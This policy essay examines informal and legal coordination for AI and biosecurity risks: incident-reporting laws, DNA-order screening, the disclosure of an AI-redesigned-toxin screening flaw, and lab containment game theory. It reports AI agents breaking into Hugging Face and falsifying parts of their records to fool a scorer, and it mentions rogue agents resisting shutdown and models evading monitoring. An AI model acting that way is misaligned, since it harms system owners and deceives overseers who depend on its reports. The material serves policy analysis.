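California has required developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office since January 2026. Developers have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

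The attack on Hugging Face might meet that last condition. In about 7% of the records they checked, Wijk and colleagues found small parts that agents had falsified. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer they wrongly believed would read the records, and that this falls short of a catastrophe. The public may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report, because the law exempts such reports from public-records requests.

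The 15-day reporting period also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. A lab that reviews its agents' records every 90 days could report an incident 105 days after it happened and still meet the deadline, while a lab that monitors its agents continuously has to report within about two weeks of the event. A rule like this doesn't reward companies for looking sooner, which is one reason METR wants them to track incidents systematically.

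The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has not, gives developers five days to make an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach. Whether the Act covers models in internal tests is disputed. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption applies to them, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). That argument is stronger for the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face attack than for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that was also involved. The European Commission may soon consider the argument, since Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

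American officials have mostly used their powers to ask questions after an incident. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions about the attack and its response, to answer by 1 October, according to IAPP (2026). Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) pointed out that a human who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. But hacking laws generally punish people who break in on purpose, and they don't require anyone to report an accident.

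Data-breach laws require prompt warnings, but most, including Australia's, put that duty on the organisation that holds the data, which can't report an intrusion it doesn't know about. Neither the Californian law nor the European one requires a lab to tell a system's owner that the lab's agent has entered it, so the owner, who needs the information most urgently, depends on the lab's goodwill.

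## DNA-order screening and a biosecurity flaw fixed in private

In October 2025 the journal *Science* published a study showing that AI could disguise the genetic code for a toxin well enough to get it past the software that DNA suppliers use to stop dangerous orders. The researchers had kept the problem secret for about two years, and they still restrict access to the most sensitive data. The details of a software flaw lose most of their value to attackers once users have patched the program, but the genetic code for a toxin still works for anyone who can find a company willing to make it.

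### How suppliers check an order

Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A researcher enters a sequence on a company's website and receives the molecule by post. Most of this DNA is used for ordinary work, such as developing vaccines, but a customer could also order part of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin.

A careful company makes two checks. Software compares the sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches. Staff then look into the customer, for example by checking the person's employer, publications and presence on sanctions lists. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* notes that the software produces many false alarms, which people have to review at some expense.

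*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy from the American think tank IFP, describes a search through more than 200 other places to stop a biological attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets. None looked as promising as DNA orders. An order for part of the smallpox virus reveals much more about the buyer's intentions than an order for pipettes, which almost every laboratory buys.

### Five companies write their own rules

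In 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* ordered a piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat. Three years later, five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, though no law required them to. According to GEN, a biotechnology magazine, the five made 80% of all synthetic genes at the time.

The founders agreed on a common protocol, described in ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. Each company would check the complete sequence of every gene order against a shared database of regulated pathogens, and would sell genes from those pathogens only to genuine research laboratories. Members later agreed not to make any sequence whose closest match is the smallpox virus.

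By 2022 the consortium had 23 members. To join, a company had to demonstrate its screening, but it did not have to take another test afterwards, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined, although China has no national rule on screening.

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a global map on which only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers, about 10%, have screening that the public can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. The figure isn't comparable with the 80% from 2009, which was a share of genes, and the big companies that screen may still make most of the world's DNA. But the share of companies matters more for stopping a determined buyer, who needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

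Few of the companies outside seem to oppose screening, but many are in countries with no policy on it. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries said their suppliers did little or no screening.

### Why a careful company is at a disadvantage

Checking sequences is now cheap. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free automated tool that screens orders while keeping them confidential. Checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A company with 10,000 new customers a year would pay about $140,000 for human checks or $12,000 for AI-assisted ones. A competitor that skips customer checks avoids this expense and can ship sooner.

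A DNA supplier that screens orders carefully gets little in return. Nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, and if somebody did, investigators might not be able to trace the material to its maker. The victims would also mostly be strangers to the supplier, whereas a software vendor that ignores a flaw risks angering its own customers.

Screening is another example of the public-good problem. One British estimate cited by IFP puts the benefit of mandatory screening at £3.50 for every £1 it costs. If a supplier that spent the £1 received a tenth of the benefit, it would get back 35p, so it would lose money on screening even though the country as a whole would gain.

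Customers can sometimes change this. IFP's researchers spoke to a German supplier that had started using a premium screening tool to avoid losing sales to customers who wanted to qualify for US research grants. The consortium's example alone had not persuaded the company.

### Rewriting a toxin's code

The Microsoft study concerned companies that do screen DNA orders. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, it began when Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, wondered in autumn 2023 whether freely available AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software would miss them.

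A gene contains the instructions for a protein, a chain of small units called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Screening software mostly looks for sequences that resemble known threats. AI design tools can propose a different chain that should fold into nearly the same shape, and the new sequence may not resemble the known threat closely enough for the software to flag it.

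Horvitz first tried this with Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, and David Baker, a protein designer at the University of Washington who later won a Nobel Prize. They redesigned the toxin ricin on a computer and sent the sequences to four DNA companies. Nearly all the sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

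The full study covered many more proteins. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the researchers generated over 75,000 variants and used another AI program to predict which would fold correctly. They then gave the sequences to four developers of screening software. They did not make any of the toxins.

The tools caught the variants inconsistently. Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) reports that thousands got through. Khan and Thorat's *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026) reports that the software caught 97% after the developers updated it. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) likewise reports that each updated tool missed a few percent.

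A 3% miss rate is less alarming here than for a chatbot, where attackers can try again. A person ordering redesigned toxins can't be sure which designs will work, so they may have to order several, and each order gives the company another chance to notice. If three orders each had an independent 3% chance of passing, all three would pass only about 0.003% of the time. The real chance is higher, since a tool that misses one design will probably miss similar ones. The calculation also holds only if somebody investigates the first flagged order instead of just cancelling it.

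It is also unclear whether the variants would have worked. A later laboratory study, which used harmless proteins as stand-ins, suggested that current design tools may not be able to preserve a protein's function while changing it enough that the updated software misses it.

### Two years of secrecy

Horvitz's team presented its early results at a workshop in Seattle in October 2023. Greg McKelvey, who led biosecurity work at the White House's National Security Council, attended and advised the team not to distribute its paper. A small group at the workshop agreed to treat the problem as a "zero-day", the security profession's word for a flaw that has no patch yet.

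The team modelled its approach on the way software vulnerabilities are disclosed, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. The table compares what the team did with Project Zero's usual rules.

| Step | Software flaw reported by Project Zero | DNA-screening flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Private notice | To whoever has to write the fix | To screening developers, DNA companies, officials and biosecurity groups |
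| Deadline | 90 days | None announced |
| Fix | Each vendor patches its own product | Four developers test and patch their tools in a joint project |
| Time to install it | 30 days after the patch | Until the team judged that enough companies had adopted it |
| Publication | Full technical details | A paper, with the sensitive data and code held back |

The confidential work on tests and patches took ten months, but the paper came out about two years after the project began. Even the embargo on Meltdown and Spectre lasted only 216 days. Under the formula used earlier for software, if rediscovery takes 1,000 days on average, there is a 48% chance that nobody else finds the flaw within two years. The 1,000-day average is again illustrative, but others could have had Horvitz's idea, because it required only public design tools and some knowledge of how screening worked.

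This secret was easier to keep than the one about processors, for several reasons. Few organisations write screening software, and the team knew who they were. Officials knew about the problem from the start. The patch had to reach only DNA companies, which are far fewer than computer owners. The developers also wanted to fix the flaw, because a screening tool that misses toxins is a poor product.

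The episode is good evidence that competitors can repair a dangerous flaw together without being ordered to, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if one of them refused. Horvitz's team could hardly have threatened to publish thousands of redesigned toxins, since the public would have suffered more than a developer that refused. Deadlines for fixing software flaws work mainly because the finder can threaten to publish, and the finder loses that threat when publication is this dangerous.

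### Who may see the data

Before publishing, the team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to reveal. Some wanted everything made public so that anyone could check the work and build on it, while others wanted to release as little as possible. The compromise was tiered access, which makes more dangerous information harder to get.

Anyone can read the paper. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds the material withheld from it. Researchers who want access must give their name, employer and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS can release material more widely if the danger passes, and another organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS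 an endowment to run the system indefinitely. *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes no leading journal had formally endorsed one like it before.

AI labs' private bounty programs for biological misuse also depend on confidentiality agreements, but in those programs the company whose model failed decides what others may learn. Giving that decision to an outside body is an improvement. AIChE calls IBBIS a neutral third party, but that is only partly true, because IBBIS has its own screening tool and one of its staff helped write the study.

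Restricting the data has drawbacks even if IBBIS is perfectly fair. The published results identify the tools by number, not name, so a DNA company can't use them to choose the best one. People who worked for the screening developers helped write the study, and outsiders need the committee's permission to check its figures.

It is debatable how much protection the restriction gives. Someone who knows a supplier that doesn't screen can order DNA for the original toxin without disguising it. The restricted data would mainly help people who have to buy from a supplier that screens. More people will be in that position if more suppliers start to screen, so the case for secrecy may get stronger with time, whereas a patched software flaw usually becomes less sensitive.

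In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), the same team tested the four patched tools on shorter pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two did well without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both improved. The researchers expect this kind of software to become less effective as design tools get better, because it looks for resemblance to known threats. Tools that predict what an unfamiliar sequence does are not ready for use. The data from this study are also available only through IBBIS.

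### When 36 of 38 suppliers shipped

A good screening tool is of little use if the company ships the order anyway. Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at MIT, and his team tested 38 suppliers by placing disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. They ordered in the name of an invented organisation with no laboratory, and the FBI knew about the test. Zakaria and colleagues report that 36 of the suppliers sent the pieces, including 12 of the 13 consortium members.

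So 24 of the 25 suppliers outside the consortium shipped (96%), compared with 92% of members. With one refusal in each group, the difference means nothing. Members may still do better on ordinary, undisguised orders, which this test didn't measure.

The consortium replied that the system had worked as intended. IFP says people hotly debated the test's method, but that several unpublished studies done with industry and government support the general conclusion that screening is inadequate. IFP's own researchers had a short fragment of the Ebola genome sent to their shared office without being asked any questions.

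Publishing such results is awkward. Reputation normally rewards careful companies, and a public list of suppliers that screen would help customers to favour them. It would also show a would-be attacker which companies to avoid. Suppose that screening catches 90% of dangerous orders wherever it exists, and that a buyer picks one supplier at random. If 20% of suppliers screen, the order gets through

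1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 82%

of the time. If 80% screen, it gets through 28% of the time. But a buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen can succeed every time in both cases.

IFP therefore wants to prevent attackers from learning which suppliers are careless. In its own model, which also allows for deterrence and repeated attempts, raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, and the benefits rise quickly after 50 to 60%. IFP sets a target of 80%. This conclusion is more hopeful than the common view that one careless supplier undoes everyone else's work, but it depends on attackers not finding out who is careless.

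IFP also concludes that two decades of voluntary effort have fallen far short of that target and that governments must require screening. A law would address the cost problem, since a careful company's rivals would have to pay for it too. Many suppliers have asked for one. On 3 June 2026, researchers, technologists and former White House officials published GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The signatories include Baker and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

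### The rules in late 2026

The US government first issued voluntary best-practice guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010. In 2024 it issued a framework telling scientists with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement for that framework within 90 days. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone with federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, keep records for at least eight years and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) with software verified by the standards agency NIST. NIST will also run simulated attacks on suppliers and their software,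 which addresses the complaint that the consortium doesn't retest its members. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that verified software has approved. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that many older machines are already in use, and the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or replace them. According to a Chinese news report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work.

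Buyers without federal funding can still use a supplier that doesn't screen orders. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that such buyers do 25% of US research on human pathogens. Someone planning an attack is also unlikely to have federal funding. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would close this gap by covering every supplier that sells to American customers. A similar House bill, introduced in August, is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). If neither bill passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

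In October 2024, Britain published detailed screening guidance for suppliers and customers, but compliance is voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory for every company selling synthetic DNA in the European Union. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that fines could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. They expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027.

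Mehta and Hopkins hope American rules will spread abroad by themselves, because US customers buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign suppliers want to sell to them. They also warn that large companies may support regulation partly because smaller rivals will find it harder to comply. Free screening tools would reduce that disadvantage.

Laws in the US and the EU would still leave out many suppliers. According to IFP, 25% of the roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA are in the US and 11% are in the EU. Together that is 36%, well short of IFP's 80% target. Another 33% are in China, so a Chinese law would raise the total to only 69%. Reaching the target would also take laws in other countries, screening by foreign suppliers that want American customers, or voluntary screening by other companies.

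## What the cases have in common, and whether this can scale to frontier risks

Volunteers and rival companies have been good at finding bugs and bad at stopping careless suppliers. A bug is found once one person spots it, but someone who wants DNA for a toxin can get it if even one supplier doesn't screen. The table compares all eight cases. A defector is anyone who doesn't do their part, such as a vendor that ignores a report.

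| Case | Who bears the cost | How cheaply others can check a claim | What happens to a defector | Who supplies the scarce labour | Harm from one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day deadline | Vendors | Cheaply, by rerunning the attack | The finder publishes the flaw | Vendors' engineers | Usually limited to one product |
| AI-found software flaws | Maintainers, often unpaid | Hours of work per report | Maintainers ignore careless finders | Maintainers and security firms | From trivial to very wide |
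| Flaws in AI models | Finders, and staff who read reports | With difficulty, since answers vary | Usually nothing | People who can judge severity | Mostly small, but large for weapons advice |
| Public red teaming | Sponsors and contestants | Cheaply, if organisers define failure in advance | A lab that fixes nothing loses nothing | A few talented attackers | Small, because it happens in a test |
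| Evaluation software | AISI, non-profits and volunteers | Fairly cheaply, with full logs | Others can't compare its scores | Engineers who maintain tests | Small, unless governments share a bug |
| Benchmarks | Benchmark authors and auditors | Expensively, with teams of engineers | Sometimes bad publicity | Expert reviewers | A wrong decision about precautions |
| Lab tests and incident reports | The lab that discloses | Only with the lab's permission | Often nothing | A few outside investigators | From minor to catastrophic |
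| DNA-order screening | Suppliers that screen | By placing test orders | It saves money | Staff who review orders and customers | Possibly an epidemic |

The 90-day deadline probably has the best record, and it is the only arrangement that lets one person alone impose a serious penalty. In the other cases, checking and punishment mostly get harder as the possible harm grows. This is partly unavoidable because nobody can responsibly threaten to publish something as dangerous as the redesigned toxins.

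Eight cases are too few to establish a rule, and the joint repair of the DNA-screening software is an exception. It succeeded even though the possible harm was enormous and nobody could punish a developer that refused to help.

Except in red-teaming contests, the people in shortest supply are usually those who check and repair things. On balance, AI has so far increased their workload, although OpenAI's automated benchmark audit suggests this could change.

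### Best shots, sums and weakest links

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that people's contributions to a public good can combine in different ways. His best-known example was an island where each resident builds a sea wall along their own stretch of coast. If the lowest wall is too low, the sea floods the island however high the others are.

| Type of good | What determines the result | Example |
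|---|---|---|
| Best-shot | The best single contribution | Finding a flaw |
| Summed | All the contributions added together | Patching a backlog of flaws |
| Weakest-link | The worst single contribution | Keeping a dangerous capability contained |

Informal coordination suits best-shot goods, where only the best contribution counts, because it doesn't matter how many people fail or do nothing. One Arena contestant wrote a family of attacks that worked on nine models, and the hundreds who found less did no harm. With summed goods, every contribution helps, but free riders leave too much undone, as with Anthropic's reports to maintainers. Paying people can fix much of that, since a paid engineer's patch is as good as a volunteer's.

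Spending money on the strongest contributor does nothing for a weakest-link good such as an embargo. If 50 people know a secret and each has an independent 99% chance of keeping it, it stays secret only about 61% of the time, and making one of them perfectly reliable would barely raise that figure.

Containment at frontier labs has the same structure if one escaped or stolen model could cause a catastrophe. Let each of ten labs have a 0.99 chance of keeping its most dangerous model contained for a year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

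0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

If each of ten labs independently has a 0.95 chance of acting safely in a given year, the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. At 0.99 per lab, the chance is about 0.90 for one year, but it falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, over ten years. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has a reliable estimate for any lab.

The labs' failures are unlikely to be independent. The next table shows how far this could change the one-year result.

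| Each lab's chance of success | Failures never coincide | Failures are independent | All ten always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Failures would never coincide if, for example, only the leading lab's model was dangerous enough to matter and the lead kept changing hands. They would tend to coincide if labs relied on the same faulty test, or if one lab's agents broke into another lab, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face. In a bad year, no lab in the last column would be left in a position to help the others, so that column is less reassuring than it looks. A shared faulty test would also mean that each lab's 0.99 was too high.

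The value of a partial agreement also depends on whether failures are accidents or somebody is looking for the weakest lab. If five of the ten labs raise their chance of a year without an accident from 0.95 to 0.99, the chance that all ten avoid one rises from 0.60 to about 0.74, so a voluntary agreement among half the labs would be well worth having. But a spy who wants to steal a model can target one of the other five. The same problem arises in IFP's model of DNA screening when few suppliers screen.

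### When a lab has reason to hold back

One advantage of weakest-link goods over summed goods is that a free rider who lowers the worst contribution spoils the result for everyone, including itself.

Say that containment costs each of the ten labs 3, and each gains 5 if all of them manage it. A lab that does its part gets 2 if the other nine do theirs, but loses 3 if any of them doesn't. Holding back gets it 0. If *Q* is the chance that all nine others do their part, it should join in when

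5*Q* − 3 > 0, or *Q* > 60%.

If the lab thinks each of the others will do so with independent probability *r*, then *Q* = *r*⁹, and *r* has to be above 94%. A lab that sincerely wants everyone to be careful could still hold back because it is only 90% sure of each competitor.

This is a coordination game, so talk and inspections could help by making each lab more confident that the others will cooperate. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* cites climate experiments in which people stopped contributing when they didn't know how much it would take to prevent disaster, even though they wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. AI labs face at least as much uncertainty about where the danger begins.

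Competition can turn it into a different game. If a lab can release its model sooner and earn an extra 4 by skipping containment, it does better to skip it even when it is certain that the other nine won't, because 4 is more than 2. Reassurance is then useless without a penalty for skipping. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs' position in these terms.

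The result depends heavily on how much a lab thinks it would lose from a failure anywhere. If it valued everyone's success at 100, an extra 4 in sales would hardly matter. Labs that disagree about the size of the danger therefore also disagree about whether they need penalties or just better information.

### Arguments that informal coordination can scale

Speed is the most obvious advantage. LMArena revised its rules within weeks of Singh and colleagues' criticism, while the US government was 15 months late with its new policy on DNA orders. But governments can move fast when alarmed. The US restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. Volunteers and companies can also be much quicker to find problems than to fix them, as Anthropic's backlog shows.

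A second advantage is that many people can look for flaws, which matters most for best-shot goods. For frontier risks, access to information limits how many people can do this. Thousands of volunteers might have found more in OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack than three investigators did, but OpenAI would have had to show them confidential data.

Many separate bodies are also harder to capture or close down than one, as the alternatives that appeared during the CVE programme's funding scare suggest. This protection is weaker in frontier AI because the evaluators mostly depend on the same few companies for access. A lab that wanted less scrutiny could cut off METR, AISI and its other testers at the same time.

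Finally, voluntary norms can develop into law. Five DNA suppliers agreed on a screening protocol in 2009, and by 2026 the US government was preparing to require verified screening for research it funds. Regulators could see which checks were practical before making them compulsory. But getting that far took 17 years, and METR said in its spring 2026 report that it expected rogue AI agents to become harder to shut down within months. Laws are also easier to write once people agree on what to measure, and there is no such agreement for frontier models.

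### Secrecy, competition and learning from mistakes

Chatham House, a British policy institute, points out that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. In a crisis, governments can't respond together to a threat they can't see. Informal coordination does little to solve this problem because it relies on people noticing what others do. Users can see when a security patch is late, but few people outside an AI lab would know if the lab had weakened its monitoring.

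Competition also affects labs that would prefer to be careful. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Mengesha notes that Anthropic's approach lets it lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This is reasonable for one company, which may gain little by holding back alone. But if every lab had the same exception, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them.

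The hardest problem is that informal norms usually improve through failure. Project Zero adjusted its deadline several times after disputes and disappointing results, and software companies learned about embargoes by watching them fail. Mengesha argues that the possible harm from advanced AI is growing and the time to respond is shrinking, so learning this way may be too dangerous for labs and governments.

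That objection is strongest if the first serious failure is also the worst. The evidence from 2026 is somewhat more encouraging, because the attack on Hugging Face was a serious failure that did limited damage, and several labs disclosed incidents afterwards. A series of small failures could give people time to build better arrangements, but small failures may not come first, and labs may not report them.

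Safety staff could miss even a clear warning if they receive too many reports. If a lab gets 1,000 alarming reports in a month, the important one may wait behind hundreds of false alarms. AI can help sort them, though the agents that analysed records for METR's investigators often made mistakes. When a report about a web browser flaw is missed, the developer may still be able to release an emergency update, but a lab may have no equivalent remedy for a stolen model.

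### Coordinators and plans made in advance

Some designs keep the volunteers and competing companies but add a central coordinator. CERT/CC can find everyone affected by a flaw, and Akrites and Gold Eagle may eventually do the same on a larger scale. Chatham House proposes a similar role for the international network of AI safety institutes, which would host rapid-response teams of experts from allied countries to handle AI emergencies. It also wants governments to give the institutes formal roles in crises. The institutes already have agreements with labs and experience of testing together.

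A coordinator helps most when people want to cooperate but don't know whom to contact, and much less when a company is unwilling to cooperate. The proposal therefore depends on what powers governments give those formal roles.

Labs and governments could also agree beforehand on what each will do in an emergency. Leading labs already have policies under which certain test results trigger stronger safeguards or stop a release, but Mengesha points out that these triggers are mostly internal. They give little guidance on what a cloud company, a power-grid operator or another lab should do next.

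Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run. An independent panel would choose scenarios, such as a model that copies itself outside a lab but can't improve itself. Labs, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans. If a lab expected its cloud provider to shut down the copied model, but the provider planned to wait for a court order, they could find this out before an incident. Detailed plans could stay confidential.

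Exchanging plans could give labs the confidence in one another that the ten-lab example requires. But plans are easy to file, and Mengesha accepts that some organisations may file impressive ones they can't or won't carry out. One suggested remedy is a bond, a sum that a company forfeits if it doesn't act as promised. In the example, a lab gets 2 by keeping the agreement and 4 by breaking it, so the bond has to exceed 2 if inspectors detect every breach, and 8 if they detect only a quarter of them. A larger bond can therefore partly make up for weak inspections, but no bond works if inspectors never detect a breach.

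Governments can prepare in much the same way. Chatham House recommends drafting agreements before a crisis, with fixed obligations and details that negotiators can adapt later. Its example is the US-led plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. The draft was ready years before countries were willing to adopt it in 2016. For AI, it also suggests emergency powers that start automatically under certain conditions, with limits set by the courts. These conditions would need careful testing, because a false alarm could shut down a harmless system and lead officials to ignore the next warning.

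### Auditors inside the labs

Independent auditors could tell everyone whether the labs are keeping their promises. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows both what such audits can achieve and how much they still depend on the company. METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research, which outsiders can't measure from a commercial product. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

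Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment, since publishing a faster way to do AI research could intensify the competition that worries safety researchers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

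Letting a second auditor see the same evidence would help, and the evidence could stay private. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk-assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If evaluators had that much access at every lab, *r* in the ten-lab example could rise a good deal. But a company that volunteers access can also withdraw it, perhaps when an audit is most important.

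### Laws that back a voluntary norm

A law could make such access permanent and leave the choice of tests to the people who understand them. The new US policy on DNA orders works roughly this way, with NIST verifying suppliers' software instead of writing it. A similar law for frontier labs could require independent audits, protect employees who speak honestly to auditors, and make companies notify the owner of any system their agents enter. This last duty would be fairly easy to check because the owner has its own records, and it would close the gap that left Australian officials uninformed for months.

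Some labs support mandatory rules in principle. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do, and would support state laws until Congress acted. A lab that already follows strict rules has a commercial reason to want its rivals to follow them too. This doesn't make the rules bad, but legislators should check whether a company's preferred version suits its own methods.

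Legal duties to report incidents can also overload the people who receive the reports. If 20 companies each sent a regulator 50 incidents a month, and each took two working days to review properly, the regulator would need about 100 full-time reviewers. A law that requires reports without funding people to review them creates the same problem that exhausted curl's developers.

### The proposal for common capability limits

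In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI had been moving towards a similar position. It had called on frontier labs to agree on shared safety principles and then, The Decoder reported, asked for coordinated action that could include slowing development. The Decoder saw a tension between this request and OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher.

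In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs use perplexity as a common yardstick. This measures the result of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. If the model gives a probability *p*ᵢ to the token that really comes next, then over *N* tokens

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ, and perplexity = exp(loss).

If a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 once and 1/8 the next time, its average loss is (0.69 + 2.08)/2 ≈ 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so labs would agree not to go below a set perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

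On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, set out the wider plan in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

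On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

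The effect can be large, according to the scores quoted in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks labs could easily game a limit by changing their training so that the loss gets worse but the finished model doesn't. And a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of teaching a model to act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

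These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone. Kaplan would also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what makes a model dangerous but harder for an outsider to check. An auditor with access to a model could recompute its perplexity on a chosen text, whereas METR's study of AI research at Anthropic relied on confidential evidence that even the experts found difficult to interpret.

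In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Companies could use the rest for safety research. The authors want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects, so they would count doubtful cases as capability work. The limit wouldn't require measuring intelligence, but inspectors would have to see what each company's computers were doing.

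Even with a better yardstick, labs would still have an incentive to defect. The proposal could give them a focal point, but Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman haven't said where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't.

The exchange did produce some cooperation, since each lab gave a rival useful information without being ordered to. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic. Four days later, Anthropic published its own curve, which Kaplan described as responding in kind. Delaying a profitable model because of an agreed limit would be a much bigger sacrifice than publishing these figures.

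### The strongest argument for a central authority

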